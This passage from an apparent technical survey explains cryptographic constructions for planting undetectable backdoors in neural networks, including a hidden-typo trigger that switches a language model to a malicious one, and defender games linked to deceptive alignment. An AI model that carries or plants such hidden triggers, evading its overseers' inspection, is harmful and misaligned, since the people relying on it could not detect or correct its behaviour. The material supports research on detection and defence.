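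So 400 units contain enough information to detect the backdoor, and a real network of this type would have far more units. The total variation distance between backdoored and honest networks is almost 1. But nobody can try $10^{880}$ candidates, and the running time of every known method for this problem grows faster than any polynomial in $n$. A problem has a *statistical-computational gap* if the data contain enough information to solve it but no efficient algorithm can do so. The backdoor depends on the assumption that continuous learning with errors has such a gap.

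Existing detectors can't exploit the pattern either. Spectral detectors, which were developed to find poisoned training examples, look for a direction in which a set of vectors varies unusually. Poisoned examples often produce such a direction, but the pancakes do not, because the slices are so close together. With $n = 100$ the secret has length 20, so neighbouring slices are 1/20 apart, while the bell curve they divide has a standard deviation of 1. Slices this fine and evenly spaced have almost exactly the same variance as the whole curve, so the variance in the direction of $s$ differs from 1 by less than one part in $10^{3000}$.

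A similar argument applies to any method that relies on simple averages over the weight vectors. Ilias Diakonikolas, Daniel Kane and Alistair Stewart proved in 2017 that such methods cannot efficiently solve closely related problems. Their proof does not use lattices or any unproved assumption, but it does not cover some algorithms that matter here. If the inner products were exact half-integers, averages would still fail, but a lattice-based algorithm could recover $s$ efficiently. The planter therefore needs the small errors, which also make the flip slightly inexact.

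### What the key is worth

The company's customers may not need this key. Bogdanov and colleagues, crediting Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with the observation, report that an outsider can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. They don't prove this, but a rough calculation makes it plausible.

The hardness proof requires $s$ to have a length of at least $2\sqrt n$, or 20 for $n = 100$, but the network reacts to much smaller changes. If an outsider adds a random vector of length 1 to an input, the vector's inner product with each weight vector is roughly standard normal, so it shifts each cosine by roughly a full period. Averaged over the outsider's random choices, the weighted sum shrinks to $e^{-2\pi^2}$, or about three billionths, of its old value. Since the average is so close to zero, the sum must be negative for some choices and positive for others, and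 a few attempts will usually reverse the decision. The outsider can also restrict the change to $n$ positions. The key still has the advantage of working at the first attempt and reversing the output at full strength, while the outsider may end up just across the boundary.

This also matters for certifying robustness. Random Fourier features may not extend the impossibility argument from certifiers who only query the model to certifiers who read the weights. If anyone can find adversarial examples closer to an input than the trigger is, the honest networks are not robust at that distance either, and a certifier could correctly reject them all.

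The construction is also limited to one hidden layer. The flip works because the output layer only adds up the cosines, so reversing them all reverses the sum. If several trained layers followed, reversing the cosines could change the output in any way. Collisions avoid this problem because when the first layer gives nearly the same values for two inputs, the later layers do too, unless they greatly magnify small differences.

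Most networks also differ from random Fourier features in that training changes every layer. A planter could still use pancake vectors as the starting weights. The trained models would remain computationally indistinguishable from honest ones, because training is efficient, and a tester who could tell the trained models apart could tell the starting weights apart by training from them. But training might destroy the relation between the weights and $s$, which would make the key useless. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a planter can prevent this.

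### The same idea with ReLU units

Goldwasser and colleagues give a second example in an appendix, for a network that averages the outputs of $m$ random ReLU units and approves if the average exceeds a threshold. The honest procedure again draws standard normal weight vectors. The planter's weight vectors have variance $1+\theta$ instead of 1 along one secret direction with only $k$ non-zero entries. Adding a multiple of this direction to an input makes the numbers that enter the units vary more. Since a ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, more variation raises the average. The backdoor can therefore turn rejections into approvals, but not the reverse.

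Finding such a direction is the sparse PCA problem, which Choudhary and colleagues later used for their backdoors in image classifiers. The evidence that it is hard comes from a problem about graphs. If each pair among a million points is connected with probability 1/2, the largest group in which every point is connected to every other will have fewer than 40 members. If 100 points picked at random are then all connected to each other, an exhaustive search would detect this *planted clique*, but the known efficient algorithms need a clique of roughly 1,000 points, the square root of the total. The planted clique conjecture is that no polynomial-time algorithm can detect cliques much smaller than the square root of the number of points. Matthew Brennan and Guy Bresler showed in 2019 that sparse PCA is hard, for suitable settings, if this conjecture holds.

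The settings in the appendix are too broad, because they include cases where a simple test finds the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues take $m$ proportional to $d$, allow $k$ to be any fixed power of $d$ below $\sqrt d$, and let $\theta$ be as large as a constant. The test works when $\theta$ is a constant. For example, let $d$ and $m$ both be one million, $k = 100$ and $\theta = 1$, and spread the secret evenly over its 100 positions. At those positions the weights have a variance of 1.01 instead of 1. A tester can estimate the variance at each position from a million weights, with a typical error of 0.0014. The difference of 0.01 is about seven times that error, and a computer can calculate all the variances in seconds.

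A smaller $\theta$ would defeat this test, but the trigger has to be longer than $1/\theta$. With $\theta = 0.1$, the planter adds a vector of length 10 to inputs of length 1, which multiplies the average by about 10.5. Any other vector of length 10 at right angles to the input multiplies it by about 10.0, so the key gives the planter very little advantage. Goldwasser and colleagues say that they did not try to optimise this version of the construction and meant it to illustrate that the method is general. This version does show that planters can hide a trigger direction in random weights without using cosines or lattices.

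### Obfuscation

For deeper networks, Kalavasis and colleagues use *obfuscation*, which rewrites a program so that it behaves as before but its code is hard to understand. They treat a network as a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. An *indistinguishability obfuscator* is an efficient random procedure for obfuscating circuits. If two circuits have the same size and give the same output on every input, it makes their obfuscated versions computationally indistinguishable. Boaz Barak and colleagues introduced the idea in 2001. Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed 20 years later that such obfuscators exist if certain well-studied problems are hard.

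The definition does not directly help a planter, because a backdoored circuit and an honest one give different outputs on triggers. Goldwasser and colleagues considered obfuscation in 2022 and judged its guarantees too weak to hide a backdoor from someone who can read the weights. Kalavasis and colleagues use a pseudorandom generator to get around the difference in outputs.

Their planter picks a secret 128-bit password and writes the generator's 256-bit output on it, $r$, into the circuit. The circuit switches to the planter's chosen output if designated bits of the input contain a string that the generator turns into $r$, together with a valid signature of the rest of the input. The planter then obfuscates the whole circuit. The proof that this looks like an obfuscated honest circuit goes as follows:

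1. Replace $r$ with a truly random string of 256 bits. A tester that noticed the change could tell pseudorandom strings from random ones, which cryptographers believe is infeasible.
2. As in the loan models, the generator almost certainly cannot produce this random string. The switch can then never fire, and the circuit gives the honest output on every input.
3. The circuit now computes the same function as the honest one. If the honest circuit has some idle gates to make the sizes equal, the definition of the obfuscator applies, and no efficient tester can tell the two obfuscated circuits apart.

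In the earlier example, where every loan model contained a random string, the honest models had to contain the same odd rule as the backdoored ones. Here the honest models contain no such rule, and obfuscation hides whether a given model has one.

The backdoor needs both the password and the signature check to be white-box undetectable and non-replicable. The proof would not work with the signature check alone, because valid signatures exist under any key, even if nobody can find them, so the circuit would never compute quite the same function as the honest one. A password alone would hide the backdoor, but any customer who bought one trigger could copy the password into other applications. The circuit in Kalavasis and colleagues' construction contains only the verification key, which is harmless to reveal. They nonetheless remark that non-replicability also depends on obfuscation, because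 a reader could otherwise see the secret signing key.

To apply this to a neural network, the planter rounds the inputs to a fixed number of binary digits, converts the network into a circuit, adds the backdoor, obfuscates the circuit, and converts the result back into a network of ReLU units. The leading digits of each input value are the message the planter signs, and the last digits carry the password and the signature. A 128-bit password and a 512-bit signature would fit into the last 32 digits of 20 input values. The trigger can therefore change each value by only a tiny amount, however many layers the original network had. The conversions introduce rounding errors, which the planter can make as small as it likes by using more digits.

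### Honest models that are already obfuscated

The theorem compares the backdoored network with an honest network after both have been converted into circuits, obfuscated and converted back. Both must be obfuscated because an obfuscated network does not resemble an ordinary one. If the bank expected an ordinary network, it could refuse delivery based on the file's size and structure alone. It would know that the company had not followed the agreed procedure, though not whether the network contained a backdoor.

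Kalavasis and colleagues defend this choice of honest model by arguing that companies have reasons to obfuscate. A network's weights can reveal trade secrets and parts of the training data, which a company that hands over the weights may want to protect. That motive is real, but no company can yet obfuscate a model this way. Bogdanov and colleagues describe the known obfuscators as far from practical and the resulting honest models as contrived. Kalavasis and colleagues agree that their own construction is purely theoretical, and ask whether weaker cryptographic tools would be enough.

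If a bank accepts obfuscated networks, reading the weights does not help it detect the backdoor, and it cannot efficiently certify robustness either. The argument about certification fails for random Fourier features but works here, because the honest obfuscated networks are robust, apart from rounding errors, whenever the original training method produces robust classifiers.

### Language models

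Text has no last digits in which to hide a password, so for language models Kalavasis and colleagues assume that the planter has a *steganographic function*, a method for hiding a string of bits in a prompt so that a matching procedure can recover it. They do not construct one, but they illustrate the idea with spelling mistakes. A word with its usual spelling stands for 0, and the same word with a common typing error stands for 1. At one bit per word, a random 128-bit password needs 128 suitable words and about 64 errors. A human reader would notice that many errors, so a practical trigger would need a subtler code or a long prompt.

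The delivered program contains two complete language models, an honest one and a malicious one. It extracts the hidden bits from each prompt and uses the malicious model if the generator maps them to the stored string. The obfuscation proof applies as before, but it requires circuits of equal size, so the honest program must also be large enough to hold a second model.

This version leaves out the signature. In a classifier, the planter can sign the leading digits of the input and put the signature into the last ones, but a prompt does not divide easily into a part to sign and a part to alter. Without a signature, anyone who obtains one trigger and knows how to read the hidden bits can put the same password into other prompts. Kalavasis and colleagues leave open even how to define non-replicability for language models.

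## Proofs that hold against testers with unlimited computing time

A tester with enough time can detect all the white-box backdoors in the previous section. It can find the secret direction in a network of random Fourier features by exhaustive search, and it can run an obfuscated network on every possible input. Bogdanov and colleagues (ICML 2026) plant a backdoor that even a tester with unlimited time would probably miss. For their class of networks, the total variation distance between backdoored and honest models tends to zero as the networks grow. To get this guarantee, the planter has to accept a backdoor that can do much less than one that gets any chosen loan approved.

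### Collisions

Like the whole-number variant of the backdoor in random Fourier features, this backdoor produces *collisions*, pairs of different inputs that the network maps to almost the same output.

Collisions matter most for networks that output *embeddings*, lists of numbers that are close together for similar inputs. For example, a picture-matching service might report a match whenever two embeddings are close. Someone with the key can add a strong noise pattern to a picture while barely changing its embedding, so the service still matches it to the original.

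The key is a vector $z$ with one entry, +1 or −1, for each of the $n$ input values. Every input $x$ collides with $x+z$. If the values are pixel brightnesses from 0 to 255, nobody would see a change of 1 in each. A planter who wants a visibly different picture can add $50z$ instead, which moves the first layer's output 50 times as far, but that distance is still minute. Because $z$ is random, the change always looks like noise, so the planter cannot choose what the altered picture looks like or make a shoe collide with a shirt. Bogdanov and colleagues leave open whether a planter could gain more control.

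### Which networks qualify

The theorem covers networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix $A$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, where $m$ is much smaller than $n$. Honest training draws every entry from the standard normal distribution and never changes it.
- The later layers may stretch or shrink distances only by limited factors. Mathematicians call such a function bi-Lipschitz.
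- The inputs are whole numbers from a bounded range.

The planter hides the key in the random first layer. The limit on stretching keeps the output for the altered input close to the output for the original. The limit on shrinking ensures that any collision in the whole network is also a collision in the first layer. The proof that outsiders cannot find collisions depends on this.

The limit on shrinking rules out many common designs. Ordinary ReLU units fail the condition, so the network has to use leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant such as 0.01 instead of setting them to zero. No layer after the first can have fewer outputs than inputs, because it would map some distant points to the same place. A classifier that outputs ten class scores therefore usually fails the condition, but an embedding network can meet it.

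### Collisions that exist but are hard to find

Engineers use random first layers of this kind to reduce the dimension of data. In 1984 William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss showed that these random projections roughly preserve the distances between points, provided that the points are fixed before the projection is drawn and that their number is at most exponential in $m$.

The guarantee fails for points chosen after seeing $A$. Since $A$ has more columns than rows, there is a non-zero vector $x$ with $Ax=0$, and adding $x$ to an input changes nothing after the first layer. *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss* (Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues, 2025) studies which restrictions on $x$ stop this attack. Requiring the entries of $x$ to be bounded whole numbers makes the problem hard. Neither restriction is enough alone, because an attacker can scale $x$ down to meet a bound,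 or scale it up until rounding to whole numbers hardly matters.

A vector $z$ of plus and minus ones splits the $n$ weights in each row of $A$ into two groups, and the row's inner product with $z$ is the difference between the groups' sums. For $n=10{,}000$, a random split leaves a difference of about $\sqrt n = 100$. The planter wants a single split that makes this difference tiny in all $m$ rows.

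Such splits exist because there are so many to choose from. A given split brings the difference in one row below $\kappa\sqrt n$, for small $\kappa$, with probability about $0.8\kappa$, and in all $m$ rows with probability about $(0.8\kappa)^m$. There are $2^n$ splits, so the expected number that succeed is

$$2^n(0.8\kappa)^m,$$

which exceeds 1 once $\kappa$ is slightly larger than $2^{-n/m}$. For $m=100$ and $n=10{,}000$, that is $2^{-100}$. If $\kappa$ is twice as large as this, an honest matrix has about $2\times10^{20}$ successful splits on average.

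Known efficient algorithms fall far short of this. The 2025 paper includes one called Cool, which goes through the columns of $A$ one at a time and adds or subtracts each, whichever keeps the running total shorter. The total's length settles at about $0.63m$, or 63 for $m=100$, while a random split gives about 1,000. Cool improves on a random split by a factor of about 16, while the best split improves on a random one by a factor of roughly $2^{100}$.

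There is also evidence that no efficient algorithm can do much better. The 2025 paper shows that anyone who could find very good splits could also solve continuous learning with errors, the problem behind the 2022 construction with random Fourier features. There, each vector $a_j$ comes with a number $c_j$, and the numbers are either all random or all equal to $\langle a_j,s\rangle+e_j$ modulo 1, with a secret $s$ and small errors $e_j$. Suppose a tester could find small whole numbers $x_j$, not all zero, for which $\sum x_ja_j$ is almost zero. It could then compute

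$$\sum_j x_jc_j=\Big\langle \sum_j x_ja_j,\,s\Big\rangle+\sum_j x_je_j \pmod 1,$$

where the equality holds if the numbers have the special form. Both terms on the right are then small, so the result lies close to a whole number. If the numbers are random, the result can fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The $x_j$ have to be whole numbers, because the $c_j$ are known only modulo 1.

*Symmetric Perceptrons, Number Partitioning and Lattices* (Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2025) proves a similar result directly from lattice problems. If approximating those problems is hard in the worst case, no efficient algorithm can do much better than methods like Cool. The proof requires $n$ to be larger than some power of $m$, so it does not apply when $n$ is only a fixed multiple of $m$. The power grows as the claimed limit gets closer to what Cool achieves.

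### Drawing the first layer and the key together

The planter does not have to search for a good split, because it can choose the split first and then draw a matrix to fit:

1. Draw $z$ at random from the $2^n$ vectors of plus and minus ones.
2. For each row, draw a vector $g$ of standard normal numbers, as honest training would, and a random target $b$ between $-\kappa\sqrt n$ and $\kappa\sqrt n$.
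3. Use the row
$$a=g+\frac{b-\langle g,z\rangle}{n}\,z.$$

Since $\langle z,z\rangle=n$, the new row's inner product with $z$ is exactly $b$. For $n=10{,}000$, $\langle g,z\rangle$ is typically about 100, so the correction changes each weight by only about 0.01. The planter then trains the remaining layers exactly as in the honest procedure.

### Why the matrix looks honest

The planter's matrices do not have exactly the honest distribution, even though each row is normally distributed apart from one constraint, which involves a random vector that the tester does not know. Call a sign vector $z$ a *solution* of $A$ if it brings all $m$ differences below $\kappa\sqrt n$, and let $N(A)$ be the number of solutions. The planter could have arrived at $A$ through any of its solutions, so matrices with many solutions appear more often than they would under the honest distribution.

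As a toy example, suppose honest training produced only two matrices, each with probability 1/2, and the first had one solution while the second had three. The planter would produce the second matrix three times as often as the first, giving it probability 3/4, so the total variation distance would be 1/4.

In general, the planter's density is the honest density multiplied by $N(A)/\mathbb E[N]$, where $\mathbb E[N]$ is the average number of solutions of an honest matrix. The total variation distance is therefore

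$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\left|\frac{N(A)}{\mathbb E[N]}-1\right|,$$

with the average taken over honest matrices. The backdoor is hard to detect if nearly all honest matrices have about the same number of solutions.

Bogdanov and colleagues prove this by bounding the average of $N^2$, which counts pairs of solutions. If the solutions were spread independently, the ratio $\mathbb E[N^2]/\mathbb E[N]^2$ would be close to 1. But two sign vectors that mostly agree give similar differences in every row, so if one is a solution, the other is more likely to be. Let $\rho$ be the share of positions where the two vectors agree minus the share where they disagree. Unless the vectors are almost identical or almost opposite, their similarity raises the probability that both are solutions by a factor of at most $(1-\rho^2)^{-m/2}$. For two random sign vectors, $\rho^2$ is about $1/n$ on average, so this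 bound is about $1+m/(2n)$.

Pairs with a large overlap raise the probability much more, but they are so rare that they hardly affect the total. Most of the variation in $N$ comes from the enormous number of pairs with almost no overlap.

Bogdanov and colleagues turn this into a bound on the distance using the *Rényi divergence*, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. Here it equals $\ln(\mathbb E[N^2]/\mathbb E[N]^2)$, and the total variation distance is at most the square root of half of it. This gives a bound of order $\sqrt{m/n}$, up to a logarithmic factor. As with random Fourier features, training the later layers does not make the tester's task easier.

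For $m=100$ and $n=10{,}000$, $\sqrt{m/n}$ is 0.1, omitting constants and the logarithmic factor. At these sizes the constants make the bound smaller, which helps the planter. When $\kappa$ is twice $2^{-100}$, the ratio $\mathbb E[N^2]/\mathbb E[N]^2$ is about 1.005, which limits the distance to about 0.036. A bank that thought a model equally likely to be honest or backdoored could then raise its chance of judging correctly from 50% to at most 51.8%, however long it computed.

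### How strong the backdoor is

Bogdanov and colleagues measure the value of the key by the backdoor's *strength*, which they define as the smallest output distance that an efficient outsider can achieve between two different inputs, divided by the largest output distance between any $x$ and $x+z$. A strength above 1 means that the key gives better collisions than anyone can find without it. For a network with $d$ layers, they prove that the strength is at least of order

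$$\frac{\alpha^d\cdot 2^{n/m}}{\sqrt n\; m^{1/2+\varepsilon}\;\gamma^{d-1}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the constant in the leaky ReLU, $\gamma\ge1$ limits how unevenly each later matrix stretches different directions, and $\varepsilon$ is any small positive number.

For $m=100$ and $n=10{,}000$, the main factor is $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. Dividing by $\sqrt n=100$ and $\sqrt m=10$ leaves about $10^{27}$, again with constants omitted. With the common setting $\alpha=0.01$, each layer divides the result by 100 even if $\gamma=1$, so ten layers leave about $10^7$, and from 14 layers on the bound gives no guarantee.

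Real computers also limit the precision of the weights. A standard 32-bit number stores a weight to about seven decimal digits. If the planter just rounds 10,000 weights to that precision, the difference in each row changes by a few millionths, far more than the target of about $10^{-28}$. The proof allows as much precision as the planter needs, and achieving full strength at these sizes would take more than 100 binary digits per weight. At ordinary precision, the key would still produce much closer collisions than Cool does.

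The proof that outsiders cannot find collisions relies on hardness results for honest matrices, but the outsider has a backdoored one. Knowing only that the two distributions are within 0.1 of each other would not be enough, because an algorithm that never worked on honest matrices might still find the key in 10% of backdoored ones. The Rényi divergence rules this out. If an algorithm succeeds on backdoored matrices with probability $p$, it succeeds on honest ones with probability at least $p^2$ divided by a number close to 1. A 10% success rate on backdoored matrices would therefore imply a rate of nearly 1% on honest ones, which contradicts the hardness assumption.

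### A small advantage that is not negligible

Statistical indistinguishability covers every tester, not only the efficient ones, so it is stronger than computational indistinguishability when both standards require a negligible advantage. But a distance of order $\sqrt{m/n}$ is not negligible, because it shrinks only polynomially as $n$ grows. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that a simple, efficient test has an advantage of that order, so their backdoored networks are not computationally indistinguishable from honest ones by the usual cryptographic definition.

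The test adds up the squares of all the weights in the first layer. Fixing each row's inner product with $z$ near zero removes almost all of the row's variation in one of its $n$ directions, so the squares in each row add up to about 1 less than they otherwise would. With 100 rows of 10,000 weights, the average total is 999,900 instead of 1,000,000. The total varies by about 1,414 from one matrix to the next, so a shortfall of 100 is hard to detect. If the bank flags every matrix with a total below 999,950, its advantage is about 0.028.

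The total variation distance is at most about 0.036, so no other test can do much better. This crude test comes close to the limit because the planter is more likely to produce matrices with many solutions. When a row has slightly smaller weights, random splits leave slightly smaller differences, so the matrix has more solutions.

If the company sold models to many banks and drew a new first layer and key for each model, the banks could detect its dishonesty by pooling their results. With 200 models, the combined shortfall is about one standard deviation. With about 2,200, the banks could identify both honest and dishonest companies correctly 95% of the time. The company could avoid this by using the same first layer in every model, since the banks would then have only one draw to test, but a leaked key would work on every model.

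Pooling their models would not help banks with limited computing time detect the 2022 backdoor in random Fourier features, because their combined advantage would still be negligible. A single bank with unlimited time would detect that backdoor from one model almost with certainty. The 2026 construction protects against every tester, including one with unlimited time, but its guarantee covers only one delivered model.

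The planter also has little room to reduce its risk of detection. In a cryptographic scheme, it can make the tester's advantage as small as it likes by lengthening the key, but here the advantage depends on the shape of the first layer. Even if that layer compressed an input of 10,000 values into a single number ($m=1$), the advantage would still be of order 0.01, and few useful networks could work with one number.

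### Which hidden behaviours a small distance allows

A small total variation distance limits what a planter can hide from a reader of the weights. Suppose that two training procedures are within distance $e$ of each other. For any property that a finished model either has or lacks, flagging the models that have it counts as a test, even if nobody could carry it out. The test's advantage is at most $e$, so the two procedures produce models with the property at rates that differ by at most $e$.

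The property could be "some input makes the model approve a loan regardless of the applicant's income". If every backdoored model has such an input and $e=0.1$, then at least 90% of honest models have one too, even though checking this might take longer than the age of the universe. If honest models never have such an input, any procedure that always plants one produces models at distance 1 from honest ones, so the planter cannot statistically hide the behaviour from someone who reads the weights.

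The backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues follows this rule because honest networks have the same weakness. The bound on $\mathbb E[N^2]$ implies that at least 99.5% of honest first layers with $m=100$ and $n=10{,}000$ have a solution, again with $\kappa$ at twice $2^{-100}$. Planting therefore adds almost nothing new to the network. The planter does know one of the solutions, but that knowledge is not a property of the delivered file. Even if a certificate showed that nobody had tampered with the network, the collisions would still exist, so a user worried about them would learn only that nobody had been given a key.

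Computational indistinguishability guarantees much less about what the models have in common. It applies only to properties that an efficient test can check, such as accuracy on a sample of loan applications. An efficient test usually cannot check whether a trigger exists. In the obfuscation scheme of Kalavasis and colleagues, for example, every backdoored network has a working password and almost no honest one does, yet efficient testers cannot tell the two kinds of network apart.

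When testers can read the weights, a planter can add a new behaviour that is computationally hidden. If the hiding must be statistical, the planter can only have secret knowledge of a behaviour that honest training already produces. This limit doesn't apply when testers can only query the model, because a random password can then hide a new behaviour from them.

### A demonstration on pictures of clothes

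Bogdanov and colleagues tried the backdoor on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 greyscale pictures of ten types of clothing, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Their network turns each 28 × 28 pixel picture into an embedding. The first layer is a fixed 256 × 784 matrix, and a penalty during training keeps the later layers from stretching some directions much more than others. A simple linear classifier applied to the embeddings identifies the type of clothing with about 89% accuracy, compared with at most about 84% for purely linear models, so a network can meet the theorem's conditions and still learn something useful.

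To make the altered pictures visibly different, they added a multiple of $z$. This would have pushed very dark and very light pixels out of range, so they first made all the pictures greyer, which lowered accuracy to about 86.5%. Their illustration shows an ankle boot, the same boot with the pattern added, and another ankle boot. The network places the altered boot much closer to the original than the other boot is.

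This shows that the backdoor works, but the theorem guarantees almost nothing at this size. With $m=256$ and $n=784$, $\sqrt{m/n}$ is about 0.57. The factor $2^{n/m}$ is about 8, and the other factors in the strength bound more than cancel it. If the planter made the inner products very small, the sum-of-squares test would have an advantage of about 0.16. Bogdanov and colleagues call the demonstration a proof of concept and leave a precise estimate of the distance at such sizes to future work.

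### Attempts to find collisions without the key

In a second experiment, Bogdanov and colleagues planted a key in single matrices with 100 columns and tried to find equally good collisions without it. Three of their methods are fast. One picks the shortest column, which amounts to changing a single input value by 1. Another runs Cool 100 times with the columns in different orders and keeps the best result. The third, KernelRound, finds a random solution of $Ax=0$ and rounds its entries, and they again kept the best of 100 runs. The table gives the size of $Az$ for the planted key and for the best vector each method found.

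| Rows | Planted key | Shortest column | Cool | KernelRound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1.6\times10^{-10}$ | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 20 | $2.6\times10^{-10}$ | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 30 | $3.3\times10^{-10}$ | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

The key outperforms the best of these methods by a factor of about 200 million to 400 million. But these keys, with a $\kappa$ of about $10^{-9}$, are too strong to be statistically hidden. Honest matrices of these sizes have solutions only down to roughly $2^{-n/m}$, which is 0.001 for ten rows and 0.1 for thirty. An honest matrix would almost never contain a key this strong, so a tester with unlimited time could recognise the backdoored ones. If the planter had stopped at $2^{-n/m}$, the key's advantage over Cool would have been a factor of about 200 for ten rows, 11 for twenty and 4 for thirty.

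Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that statistical indistinguishability fails for such small $\kappa$, but suggest that the matrices may still be computationally indistinguishable. That can hold only in a loose sense, because the sum-of-squares test works just as well for very small $\kappa$. Plausibly, no efficient test does much better than that one. As evidence for their suggestion, they report that the rows of a backdoored matrix passed a standard test of whether numbers are normally distributed. This evidence is weak, because the test checks the shape of each row's distribution and cannot detect a relation between the weights and a secret vector.

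They also tried LLL, an algorithm for finding short lattice vectors, which recovers the key if $\kappa$ is small enough. For matrices with up to 50 columns and about a third as many rows, it failed whenever $\kappa$ was at least $10^{-m/3}$, or about $10^{-5}$ for 15 rows. They expect rounding errors to defeat LLL on larger matrices, but an attacker could try again with more precise arithmetic.

### Proving who trained a model

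An honest developer could use the same construction to prove that it owns a model. It trains the network with a planted $z$ and keeps $z$ secret. If someone else later claims the model, the developer reveals $z$, and anyone can run the network on $z$ and on the all-zero input to check whether the outputs nearly match. An efficient impostor has only a negligible chance of producing a vector that passes. The developer can use this proof only once, because anyone who has seen $z$ can repeat it. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest using zero-knowledge proofs, which would let the developer show that it knows a suitable $z$ without revealing it.

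The theorem covers the model exactly as the developer released it. A thief who can edit the weights could draw a new vector $z'$ and apply the planter's correction to the stolen first layer. This would change each weight by only about 0.01 for $n=10{,}000$, so the network would probably work about as well as before. The thief's $z'$ would then pass the check, while the developer's $z$ would fail because the correction would change each row's inner product with $z$ from almost zero to about 1. To settle the dispute, the developer would need other evidence, such as a dated record of the original weights.

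## Proofs about recognising a trigger when it arrives

In the constructions above, the bank has to judge the model before using it. Once the model is in service, the company can exploit its backdoor only by submitting a doctored application, which gives the bank a trigger to examine. The bank then only has to decide whether to trust the model's answer to that one application.

Searching a network for triggers can be extremely hard. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) studies the problem of deciding whether a ReLU network has some small patch that forces a chosen output, whatever the rest of the picture shows. This problem is complete for the class $\Sigma_2^P$, which computer scientists believe to be harder than NP. Someone who guessed the right patch would still have to check every picture that could carry it. A defender who only has to judge a single picture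 doesn't need to guess the patch or check all those pictures.

Christiano and colleagues, who did this work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in Berkeley, turned the defender's problem into a game.

### The game

The models in the game answer yes or no to inputs of $n$ bits. Both players know the class of functions that the models come from, such as all networks with a given architecture. The game has four steps:

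1. The planter chooses a probability distribution over inputs and an original function $f$ from the class.
2. A random draw from this distribution determines the trigger, $x^*$.
3. The planter chooses an altered function $f^*$ from the class. It must disagree with $f$ on $x^*$, and may disagree with $f$ on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of random inputs.
4. A coin toss determines whether the defender receives $f$ with a fresh random input, or $f^*$ with $x^*$. The defender has to decide which pair it has.

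The defender receives the function's complete description and knows $\varepsilon$. It can draw more random inputs and run the function on them, but it has no copy of the other function for comparison. The planter knows the defender's method in advance. Guessing wins half the time, and a class is *$\varepsilon$-defendable* with confidence $1-\delta$ if some method wins with probability at least $1-\delta$ against every planter.

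The planter in this game doesn't choose the trigger, which is odd because a company that sells approvals would rather choose its own. But without some restriction of this kind, the defender has no chance.

### Why the trigger is random

Christiano and colleagues explain this with a class of very simple functions. Each function accepts exactly one $n$-bit string, and the inputs are uniformly random.

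Suppose the planter could see $x^*$ before choosing $f$. It could then choose $f$ to be the lock that opens for $x^*$, and $f^*$ to be a lock that opens for some other random string. The two locks disagree on only two strings. Either pair the defender might receive consists of a lock with a random combination and an unrelated random string. The pairs have the same distribution, so even a defender with unlimited time can do no better than guess. The planter has removed a backdoor that was already in $f$, so $f^*$ contains nothing unusual to find.

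In the actual game, the planter has to commit to $f$ before the trigger $x^*$ is drawn at random. The trigger is therefore almost certainly not the combination of $f$, so $f$ rejects it and $f^*$ has to accept it. Only one lock in the class accepts $x^*$. The defender can therefore flag any input that opens the lock it received, and it will be wrong only if a random input opens $f$, which has probability $2^{-n}$.

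The same symmetry would return if the planter could choose the trigger. As ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* explains, the planter would look for two functions that agree on most inputs and use an input on which they disagree as the trigger, so nothing would show which function was the original.

### VC dimension and PAC learning

How well the defender can do depends on how flexible the class of functions is. A class *shatters* a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling them yes or no, some function in the class produces those labels. The *VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension* of a class is the size of the largest set it shatters.

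The class of rules that approve every applicant whose income is above some threshold has VC dimension 1. Some threshold approves any given applicant and another denies them, but no threshold approves the poorer of two applicants and denies the richer. The class of locks also has VC dimension 1, because no lock accepts two strings. The class of all functions on $n$-bit inputs shatters the whole input space, so its VC dimension is $2^n$. Shattering $d$ inputs takes at least $2^d$ different functions, so a class whose functions can each be described in $R$ bits has VC dimension at most $R$.

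VC dimension determines how many examples a learner needs. In 1984 Leslie Valiant defined what is now called *PAC learning* ("probably approximately correct"). The learner sees random inputs labelled by an unknown function from the class. With high probability, it must output a hypothesis that disagrees with the function on only a small fraction of inputs, whatever the function and the input distribution. Learning is efficient if the running time is polynomial in $n$ and in the reciprocals of the allowed error and the allowed probability of failure. With no limit on time, the number of examples needed is roughly the VC dimension divided by the allowed error.

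### Defenders with unlimited time

Let $d$ be the VC dimension of the class. Christiano and colleagues prove that some method wins with probability at least $1-15d\varepsilon$ against every planter, and that against every method some planter can hold the defender to

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\;1-\tfrac12(d-1)\varepsilon\right).$$

So reliable defence is possible if and only if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$.

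Suppose $\varepsilon$ is at least $1/(d-1)$. The planter takes $d-1$ inputs from a shattered set, makes them equally likely and labels each by a coin toss. This is possible because the class contains a function for every labelling of the set. The planter then reverses the label of $x^*$. The labelling is still random, so the defender sees the same distribution whether or not the label was reversed. For smaller $\varepsilon$, the planter moves some of the probability to one more input, whose label it never reverses, and the defender has to guess only when it receives one of the others.

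The defender's strategy is to learn the original function from the possibly altered one. It relies on a prediction method by David Haussler, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth, which uses $m-1$ random labelled examples to predict the label of another random input and is wrong with probability at most $d/m$. The defender proceeds as follows:

1. It draws $m-1$ random inputs and labels them with the function it received.
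2. From these examples alone, it predicts the label of the input it has to judge.
3. It repeats this many times with fresh examples, and flags the input if most of the predictions contradict the received function's own answer.

Each batch must be large enough to predict the original function $f$ well, but small enough that it probably contains no input where $f$ and the altered function $f^*$ disagree. If $m$ is just above $1/(5\varepsilon)$, the probability that a batch is contaminated by such an input is at most 1/5. The other batches have exactly the labels that $f$ would have given. Since the planter fixed $f$ before $x^*$ was drawn, the trigger is an ordinary random input relative to $f$, and the prediction from a clean batch is $f(x^*)$ with probability at least $1-d/m$. The altered function gives the opposite label, and this disagreement exposes the trigger. Voting across $r$ batches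 handles the contaminated ones, because the probability that they make up a quarter or more of the batches is at most $e^{-r/200}$.

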